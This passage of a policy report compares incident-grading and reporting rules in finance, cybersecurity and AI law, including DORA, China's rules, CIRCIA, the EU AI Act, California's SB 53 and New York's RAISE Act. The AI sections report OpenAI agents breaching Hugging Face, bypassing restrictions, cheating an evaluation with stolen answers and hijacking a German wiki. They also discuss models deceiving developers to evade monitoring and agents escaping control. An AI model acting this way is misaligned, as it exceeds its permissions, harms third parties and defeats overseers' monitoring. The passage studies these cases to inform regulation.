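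Under DORA, if an attacker gets into a critical system and could cause data losses, the incident is major without meeting a second threshold. The Commission reasons that the effects of an intrusion may not be known at first and can turn out to be serious. This is a pre-harm trigger, a test that an event can meet before anyone has confirmed any harm.

### Grading an outage as it happens

An invented bank has 900,000 customers on its payments app, all in one country, who make 500,000 payments on an average day. At 9:00 on a Monday, a faulty software update makes some payments fail, and staff notice at 9:10. Nobody has attacked the bank, no data is lost, and the bank expects the problem to cost it about €40,000.

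| Time | What the bank knows | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 60,000 customers affected (7%) and 20,000 failed payments (4% of a normal day) | None |
| 11:05 | The app has been partly down for more than two hours | Duration |
| 12:30 | 130,000 customers affected (14%) and 45,000 failed payments (9%) | Duration, customers |
| 13:00 | A manager grades the incident as major | |
| 15:00 | The app works normally again | |

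The bank now has four hours, until 17:00, to send a first notification. If it sends one at 16:30, it must send a fuller report by 16:30 on Thursday and a final report on the causes within a month of that.

People can disagree about an incident's grade, even though it looks objective. By 11:05 the bank's helpline has taken 200 calls. If the bank treats them as repeated complaints from different customers, the outage has already met two thresholds, and a manager who grades it at once must notify the supervisor by about 15:00. The bank can wait for the customer count if it treats the calls as ordinary requests for help.

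Publicity can also decide the grade, so two outages that do the same damage can get different grades if only one is in the news. If engineers had repaired the app at 10:50, the outage would have met only one threshold, through its 130,000 affected customers, and a single news story could have met the second. Supervisors have good reason to want to hear about failures that are in the news.

Notifications are also supposed to arrive within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident, which here would be 9:10 on Tuesday. However, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm that first grades an incident as major after those 24 hours has four hours from that decision. If the bank's managers argued about the helpline calls until noon on Wednesday and then graded the incident as major, their notification would be due at 16:00 that day. The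 American nuclear rule avoids this delay because its eight hours run from discovery.

The regulation has two safeguards against late reporting. The notification must state when the firm detected the incident, so a supervisor can see a long delay and ask about it. A firm can also report an incident as major and later regrade it as non-major, so it does not have to be certain before it reports. Neither safeguard helps if the firm never grades the incident as major.

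### Adding small failures together

DORA also covers failures that are individually too small to report. A firm must treat them as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. It must check for such groups every month, although the smallest firms are exempt.

Suppose the bank's login server fails for 70 minutes in March and locks out 50,000 customers. In May the same fault causes an 80-minute failure that locks out 60,000 others. Neither failure meets any of the thresholds on its own. Together they affect 110,000 customers and last two and a half hours, which meets two thresholds, so the bank must report them. The Commission reasons that repeated failures with one cause can be a sign of serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

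American nuclear plants report each airlock failure separately and leave it to the regulator and other readers to spot a pattern. DORA requires the firm to look for the pattern itself, which spares the supervisor hundreds of trivial reports. But each firm sees only its own failures. If a fault at one software supplier briefly disrupts 50 banks but is not major for any of them, no bank has to report it, however large the combined disruption.

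Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrow DORA's aggregation rule for a set of AI incident criteria. Missing a pattern of failures spread across firms would probably matter more for AI, because thousands of businesses can use the same model and each may see only one or two of its failures.

### China's four grades

In September 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November. They apply to everyone who owns or manages a network in the country or provides services through one. An operator that becomes aware of an incident must place it in one of four grades. English translations name the grades differently, so the names and figures in this table follow Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting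 Measures* (2025), which lists further criteria.

| Grade | People whose personal data leaked | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Complete outage of critical infrastructure | People without essential services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | More than 100 million | More than 100 million | More than 6 hours | More than 10 million |
| Major | More than 10 million | More than 20 million | More than 1 hour | More than 1 million |
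| Relatively major | More than 1 million | More than 5 million | More than 10 minutes | More than 100,000 |
| General | Fewer | Less | Shorter | Fewer |

Any one of these figures is enough for a grade, whereas DORA normally requires two thresholds. Some criteria would not appear on a Western scale. If hackers put illegal content on a company's website, the incident can be "relatively major" once the content has 10,000 views or 1,000 social media shares, according to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. JETRO also gives a longer outage threshold, 30 minutes, for critical infrastructure at this grade.

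China requires operators to report cybersecurity incidents in the top three severity grades, and the deadline depends on the type of operator. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* lists the deadlines as one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, two hours for central government bodies, and four hours for everyone else.

If an incident is in the top two grades, whoever receives the report must pass it to the national authorities in Beijing within 30 minutes for critical infrastructure and within an hour otherwise. A power company and a shoe retailer with equally serious incidents therefore have different deadlines, but reports of a very serious incident at either should reach those authorities within five hours.

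Latham & Watkins considers even "general" incidents, the lowest grade, reportable, but JETRO and Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) limit the duty to the top three grades. The measures seem to support the narrower reading, because the article that creates the duty names only those three grades in the English translation, China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

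On that reading, an early undercount can remove the duty to report. Suppose a retailer discovers a leak and first estimates that it affects 700,000 people. That estimate makes the incident "general", so the retailer does not have to report it under these rules. If the true number is 1.2 million, the retailer should have reported the leak within four hours, but it may need days to find that out. China's law on personal information separately requires companies to notify the authorities of leaks, so the retailer might have to report it anyway.

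On the official form, an operator must tick an initial grade and cite the criterion behind it. When the facts are unclear, the operator can send the basic details first and add the causes and likely consequences later. Penalties are heavier if a late, false or incomplete report leads to serious harm, but an operator that took sensible precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may get a reduced penalty or none.

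The thresholds are high enough that most companies do not have to report. JETRO tells Japanese businesses in China that they are unlikely to have a reportable incident because they hold limited amounts of data. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that China also uses four severity levels in its guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI.

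### The American scale for coordinating a response

The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema dates from 2016, when President Obama issued a directive on how federal agencies should work together after a cyberattack. It has six levels:

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to critical infrastructure on a wide scale, to the stability of the government or to American lives |
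| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May have an impact on them |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to have an impact on them |
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

An incident at Level 3 or above is a "significant cyber incident". Agencies coordinate their response to these incidents mainly through a temporary body called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The FBI leads the investigation of the attackers, the cybersecurity agency CISA leads help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence work.

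This severity rating triggers an escalation, a use that the IAEA rules out for INES. It works better here because the levels describe what an incident is likely to do, so officials do not have to wait for confirmed damage. In December 2020, the government learned that hackers had entered federal networks through software updates from SolarWinds. The three agencies formed a coordination group within days, long before they knew how many networks the hackers had used or what they had taken.

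Acting too soon also does much less harm than in a nuclear emergency. If officials rate an incident too high, some agencies hold unnecessary meetings, but nobody has to evacuate. Under the directive, a group can also form when two or more agencies request it, so a dispute over the level need not delay the response.

The schema imposes no duty on the company that was attacked. Congress imposed reporting duties separately in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and transport to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

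These duties begin only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. The agency published its proposal in April 2024 and estimated the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

Under the proposed rule, a company would report an incident based on its effects, such as a substantial loss of data or access to its systems, or disruption to its ability to do business. It would not have to work out a level on the schema. The government, which receives reports from many companies, then judges national importance by deciding under the act whether an incident, or a group of related ones, is "significant". This avoids DORA's problem with many small failures that share a single cause, provided each failure is large enough to be reported.

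### A British category with no duties attached

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit that grew out of the British insurance industry, began rating cyber events publicly in February 2025. It grades events from Category 1 to Category 5 by the financial loss to the UK and the number of organisations affected. A committee of experts decides the category after the event. The Centre is not a regulator, and its ratings do not require anyone to report, evacuate or pay.

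The Cyber Monitoring Centre has published two well-known ratings. One was for the April 2025 cyberattacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks, and some Co-op shops ran short of food. In June the Centre rated the attacks Category 2 and estimated the total loss at £270 million to £440 million. It treated them as one event because they happened close together, they used similar methods, and one group claimed responsibility for both. DORA has no equivalent way to combine incidents at separate companies.

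The second rating was for an attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks from the start of September. On 22 October the Centre rated it Category 3 and estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, with a likely range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations, including suppliers left without orders. The Centre considered it the most economically damaging cyber event in the country's history.

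In late September, the government announced a guarantee for a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers. The Centre's rating came more than three weeks later, too late to guide that decision, but the delay gave the Centre time to study how the shutdown had spread through the supply chain.

The two cases also show that victims' own losses can be a poor measure of an event's total damage. Other companies suffered much of the damage from the Jaguar Land Rover attack, and the carmaker could not have counted their losses on the first day. If British law had tied a reporting deadline to this scale, the company would have had to estimate the losses of thousands of other firms while its own computers were down.

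A rating without consequences gives the victim little reason, apart from embarrassment, to argue for a lower one. This could change if insurers wrote the categories into their contracts. If a policy paid out only for events rated Category 3 or higher, for instance, a lot of money would depend on whether an event was rated Category 2 or 3.

### Is a combined grade worth it?

A combined grade saves work because a firm can use one set of figures to determine whether to notify its supervisor, its board and its customers. Supervisors can compare reports more easily because the reports follow the same criteria. The duties are also proportionate, at least in principle, because firms don't have to report minor faults externally. The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial regulatory agencies, records 3,383 major incidents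 in DORA's first year. That is an average of 0.18 per firm under the law, or about one every five and a half years, although the average for banks was 0.57.

The drawback is that firms have to grade an incident while they are trying to repair the system. When EU agencies consulted on the draft rules, many respondents complained that the classification was too complex and that reporting made it harder for firms to deal with an incident. The agencies gave firms more time for the later reports, but firms still have to do the first grading during the worst hours of the incident.

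When several duties depend on one grade, a single grading mistake can affect them all. If a bank wrongly grades an outage as minor, its supervisor, board and customers may all remain uninformed. With a separate test for each duty, the bank could get one wrong and still meet the others. The bank also has a reason to choose the lower grade, since it then avoids three reports and some difficult questions. INES ratings come under similar pressure even without a legal duty attached.

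The first-year figures give little evidence that the test catches only serious events. Two thirds of the major incidents caused minor or no disruption to customers and transactions. Almost 60 percent affected fewer than 1,000 customers, and about half reportedly cost less than €1,000. The agencies suggest that the impact was low because firms detected and contained problems quickly, but a test that is too easy to meet would produce the same result. At a small firm, a few hundred customers can be more than 10 percent of the total, and two hours of downtime is not unusual.

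The cost figures are also doubtful. Firms should include the time their staff spend on an incident, so a reported cost of zero for a major incident is hard to believe, and the agencies suspect incorrect reporting. If firms cannot estimate the cost properly for a final report a month or more later, they are unlikely to estimate it accurately within hours.

The total of 3,383 also counts some events more than once, so it doesn't measure how often the EU's financial system goes wrong. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped the central banks' main payment system, T2, for about ten hours, and each firm for which this was a major incident had to report it. Many small banks also share one supplier, so a single failure can produce dozens of reports.

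The agencies found that firms do not yet apply the criteria consistently across sectors and countries. One company that handles market data graded its incidents too high for so long that it inflated the total for its whole sector. The agencies also suspect that some payment-related incidents are missing from the figures, possibly because firms did not select every category that applied.

The survey does not show whether firms delayed grading or deliberately graded incidents too low. It has no figures on how long grading took, and it includes only incidents that firms graded as major, so any that a firm wrongly graded lower are missing. DORA requires firms to keep records of all their incidents, so supervisors could look for such cases by comparing these records with the reports they received. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is unclear whether DORA's mild-looking results reflect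 honest grading.

DORA's approach seems reasonable for banks, mainly because the thresholds use figures that a bank already has, such as how many payments failed and how long the app was down. The approach would be safer if the deadline ran from the discovery of the failure, and if firms had to notify the supervisor whenever they had not settled on a grade within 24 hours.

Gomez and colleagues prefer thresholds of this kind for AI to vaguer legal wording, because people can measure them. But they point out that an AI developer may see its model give dangerous help and not see the harm that follows. A bank will usually have a better count of its affected customers after an hour, while such a developer could wait months and still have no data on the harm.

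## What AI laws require to be reported

The AI laws require a company to report an event if it fits one of a few legal descriptions, most of which apply only after someone has been harmed. The company does not have to grade the event, whereas under DORA a bank must grade an outage to find out whether it has to report it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks). California passed a law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. The EU has separate reporting duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

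### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or controlling a safety function in a lift. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
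- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) explains how the Commission would apply these tests. Serious harm to health includes a hospital admission, a life-threatening injury or a birth defect, much as in the medicines guideline. Damage to property must leave it unfit for its purpose and should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

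The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace and the corruption of patient records that nobody can reconstruct. If a faulty AI system blacked out a country for ten hours before engineers restored power, the blackout would probably not qualify under this heading, although any deaths could qualify under the first. The grid company would still have to report the blackout under EU cybersecurity rules, which require an early warning within 24 hours. Where such rules already apply, the draft limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. A bank covered by DORA would therefore report a failure of its credit-scoring system under DORA, and would report it under the AI Act only if the system discriminated.

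The reporting duty does not cover near misses, so the first report can come only after the first harm, although the Commission describes the duty as an "early warning system".

### Deadlines and the causal link

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries.

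Suppose that in 2029 the doors of a new AI-controlled lift close on a passenger, who spends the night in hospital. The building's owner tells the provider on 3 March. On 8 March the provider's engineers find log entries suggesting that the AI system misread a sensor. The provider must now report immediately, and no later than 18 March. If the passenger had died, the provider would have had to report as soon as it suspected a link, and no later than 13 March.

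The 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the *serious incident*, and an accident is a serious incident only if the AI system contributed to it. A provider could therefore argue that it became aware of one only on 8 March, which would move the deadline to 23 March. Regulators would probably reject this argument, because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report where one is needed to meet the deadline. Under the Commission's draft, providers should also send an initial report if they cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. Counting the 15 days from when the provider heard about the accident would have avoided the argument.

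The causal test is fairly broad. An AI system counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without its failure, even if a person made the final decision. For example, a system that produces a wrong credit score still counts as a cause if a bank employee refuses a loan because of that score. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors.

Under Article 73, the reporting period also "shall take account of the severity of the serious incident". Neither the article nor the draft guidance defines severity levels. The natural reading is that 15 days is a maximum, and that a provider whose system has hospitalized 20 people should report sooner. The provider must later assess the risk and take corrective action, but it does not have to rate the incident on a scale. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect an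 investigation of the causes. The authorities must act within seven days of receiving the report.

### When the high-risk duty takes effect

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to report failures of high-risk systems, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't cover any systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in another chapter, and its date did not change. But one of the postponed sections contains Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Article 6 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

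This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, because the Omnibus does not specify Article 73's status in the meantime. It is consistent with the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which lists what the Commission and national authorities began enforcing in August. The list covers the rules on general-purpose models, transparency and prohibited practices, but not the high-risk duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss likewise tells clients that the obligations for high-risk systems have moved to the new dates, and makes no exception for incident reports.

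Many systems will be exempt from the reporting duty even after those dates. The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. If a recruitment tool launched in 2026 and still sold unchanged in 2029 illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, its provider would not have to report this under Article 73. Few AI products stay unchanged for three years, so the effect of this exemption will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

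The Commission's guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus later in November 2025, it listed the guidance as still under preparation. No final version seems to have appeared since, and the new dates have made it less urgent.

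When the duty takes effect, most reports will go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The Omnibus adds an exception for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, if OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, it would report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

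### General-purpose models in the EU

The duty that matters now is a different one. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act gives no number of days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does:

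| What the model led to | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | Not covered | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days (2 if widespread) | 15 days |

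The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Reports should also include information about patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, so the AI Office may learn of a near miss after a more serious incident has occurred.

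The Commission has published a reporting template for these incidents, separate from the draft template for high-risk systems. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make early reports easier for a company's lawyers to accept, though a report could still lead to an investigation.

Two OpenAI incidents have shown how uncertain the duty is. In one, the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which looks like the kind of cybersecurity breach that the Code covers. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the AI Act required this incident to be reported but may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta consider even this one unclear. One reason for doubt appears in TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*: the duties under Article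 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. The agents also used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the argument would be weaker if that model was on sale in Europe.

In the other case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company reported it to the Commission. As TNW points out, nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. OpenAI's decision to report suggests that a company worried about the AI Office may report more than the text requires.

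The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global turnover, but the unit responsible had only 36 staff, according to TNW. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. Its questions included how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission would not have needed to ask for this if it had received a full set of reports.

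### California's four kinds of incident

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
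- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

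These thresholds can produce odd results. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and steals $900 million from banks without injuring anyone. Because the loss is below $1 billion, the theft is reportable only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth description requires. But if an agent escapes and causes an accident that breaks someone's wrist, the developer must report it.

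The deception test is the only one that a developer can meet before anyone is harmed, and it is hard to apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face breach. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But they may just have used every available means to finish the task, and the public does not know whether they tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skills on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest part is showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

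These conditions must all hold at once, and a developer often cannot tell whether they do without a thorough investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require the developer to have it first. Deciding whether a model "deceived" anyone takes judgement, whereas a nuclear technician can see that a valve is shut. Gomez and colleagues have since tested legal triggers of this kind and found that they miss too much.

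A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require harm, so only the fourth can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

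The law's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

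Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. If only one or two incidents a year meet the reporting criteria, officials may struggle to give much detail without revealing which companies were involved.

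Arnold and Llerena argue that the law could cover many more events because the report takes so little work. They would include security failures and unexpected signs of dangerous capabilities, and let developers send a simple notice first and the details later. The FDA's experience with uninformative drug reports is a reason for caution. But there are only a few frontier developers, so regulators could probably handle a broader reporting requirement, as long as it did not cover every minor misstep by every agent.

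### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 had a broader definition. It covered the theft of model weights, a model acting on its own initiative and the failure of important controls, even if nobody was hurt, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

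The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes this as more demanding than the rules companies face in Europe. New York's deadline is shorter than most of the EU's, but longer than the two days the EU allows for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's Code also covers some breaches that New York's definition leaves out.

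Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to report incidents. A House bill introduced in 2024, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST to work on voluntary reporting, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Federal agencies issued guidance in October 2026, but it is not binding.

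Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with that document instead, even if it does not provide for reports to California. If the state used this power, companies would have fewer forms to fill in, but California's officials might have to rely on the federal government to tell them about an incident.

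### How the laws compare

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Formally since August 2026; in practice probably from December 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Must harm have happened? | Yes | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Yes, except for some deception by a model | As in California |
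| Near misses | Not reportable | Only as background to a serious incident | Only if they involve such deception | As in California |
| Aggregation | No rule for adding small incidents together | Similar serious incidents can share a report | No rule | No rule |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
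| What the public learns | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report |

None of these laws has a rule like DORA's for adding up small failures with the same cause. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries must be met in a single incident. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. If several companies' AI agents gradually push up the price of a medicine by reacting to one another, each provider could truthfully say that its own system did very little.

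Reports under these laws also receive no public severity rating. Someone who reads in 2027 that California received three reports will not know whether they concerned a minor injury or a disaster, unless officials choose to explain. In Europe, the law did not require OpenAI's report about the wiki to be published. People learned of it because the Commission confirmed it.

Like the deadlines for American nuclear plants, the EU's make more sense as a guide to how soon an authority may need to act than as a severity scale. If the EU's four deadlines, which range from two days to 15, were a severity scale, a stolen model would rank above a death, and a damaged power substation would rank above both. An incident that killed 300 people would have the same deadline as one that killed a single person. A disruption may still be spreading and a stolen model may be about to be misused, whereas a death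 has already happened, even if the fault behind it can kill again.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose on Monday 1 March 2027, an American AI company discovers that an intruder copied the weights of one of its frontier models three weeks earlier. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards or monitoring. The company sells access to the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. It doesn't know who the intruder is and knows of nobody who has been hurt.

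The EU's high-risk rules would not require a report, even if they were fully in effect, because the theft has caused none of the four harms. The theft is hard to classify as serious harm to property under the draft guidance, because the company's own copy still works.

The Code of Practice is the only one of these rules that clearly covers the theft, and it gives the company five days, until Saturday 6 March, to tell the AI Office. If the intruder had taken an unreleased internal model, the company could argue, as with the Hugging Face breach, that Article 55 did not yet apply. The weakest reporting duty might then apply to the company's newest and most capable model, which a thief would probably want most.

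California's law covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so the company does not have to report it. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the company does not have to report it there either. Under New York's original bill, the company would probably have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. If the intruder had also taken the names and Social Security numbers of 1,000 Californian employees, the company would have to notify those employees and the state's attorney general under an older data breach law.

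Arnold and Llerena think that model theft should be reportable even when it has harmed nobody. The NRC's separate entry for lost or stolen radioactive material is a precedent, since a hospital that loses a dangerous source has to report the loss without waiting to learn whether anyone has found it.

Now suppose that in June a criminal group uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. The theft now meets California's definition, and the company has 15 days to report from the day it discovers this. But the company may never find out that it has something to report, because the criminals have no reason to say which model they used and the company cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

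## Severity scales for AI incidents

The reporting laws would not give the model theft in that example a severity rating, even after the patient's death in June. Two public scales would, but their ratings would differ. In the OECD's terms, the theft would probably be a "serious hazard" from the first day, because someone could plausibly use the model to kill. Researchers at MIT rate published accounts of AI incidents on a scale from 1 to 5. On their scale, the theft would be at the lowest level for physical harm until June and then at Level 3.

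### The OECD's two ladders

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and laws. They propose one ladder for harm that has happened and another for harm that could happen:

| | Harm has happened | Harm could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | **Incident:** injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | **Hazard:** could lead to an incident |
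| Middle | **Serious incident:** a death, or a serious form of any of these harms (for infrastructure, the disruption must also be irreversible) | **Serious hazard:** could lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| Highest | **Disaster:** a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope | No separate level |

The scales contain no numerical thresholds. Perset and Aranda took the wording for serious incidents largely from a draft of the EU AI Act, and they leave each country to decide what "serious" means. Whether an event counts as a disaster also depends on where it happens. If a faulty AI system cut off the water supply of 50,000 people, it might be a disaster on a remote island but might not be one in a large country that could send water tankers the same day.

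Unlike most of the AI reporting laws, these definitions allow a series of small incidents to add up to a serious one.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) made the severity scales part of a reporting form. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are compulsory, including the one on severity. The person filling in the form chooses one or more of hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other", so they can record that an event did a little harm but might have done much more.

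On the form, the number of deaths, the money lost, the number of people affected, the date and the country are all optional. Anyone can fill it in, including the company that built the system and the person it injured. If the company ticks "incident" and the injured person ticks "serious incident", the framework has no rule for deciding between them. Regulators who adopt the form can make more of the questions compulsory. The figures for harm would be a good place to start, because other people could use them to check the severity rating.

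### Putting numbers on harm

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the press, that volunteers and experts submit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, rated about 100 of its entries, with two people classifying each incident independently. The database's *CSETv0* page, which defines the severity levels, lists 46 incidents as "negligible", 19 as "minor", 12 as "moderate", 6 as "severe" and 16 as unclear. The scale also had a higher level, "critical".

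CSET rated near misses and actual harm on the same scale. Its "Severe" level, for example, covered events in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A warehouse robot that narrowly missed a worker could get the same rating as one that killed a worker. INES avoids this by rating near misses no higher than Level 3. CSET did record separately whether an event was a near miss, but a reader could not tell from the severity level alone whether anyone was hurt.

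In a later framework, CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, the centre separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as biased treatment. MIT's AI Incident Tracker took its harm categories from CSET and added measurable criteria. It originally had ten categories:

- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage
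- malicious content, differential treatment, and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy

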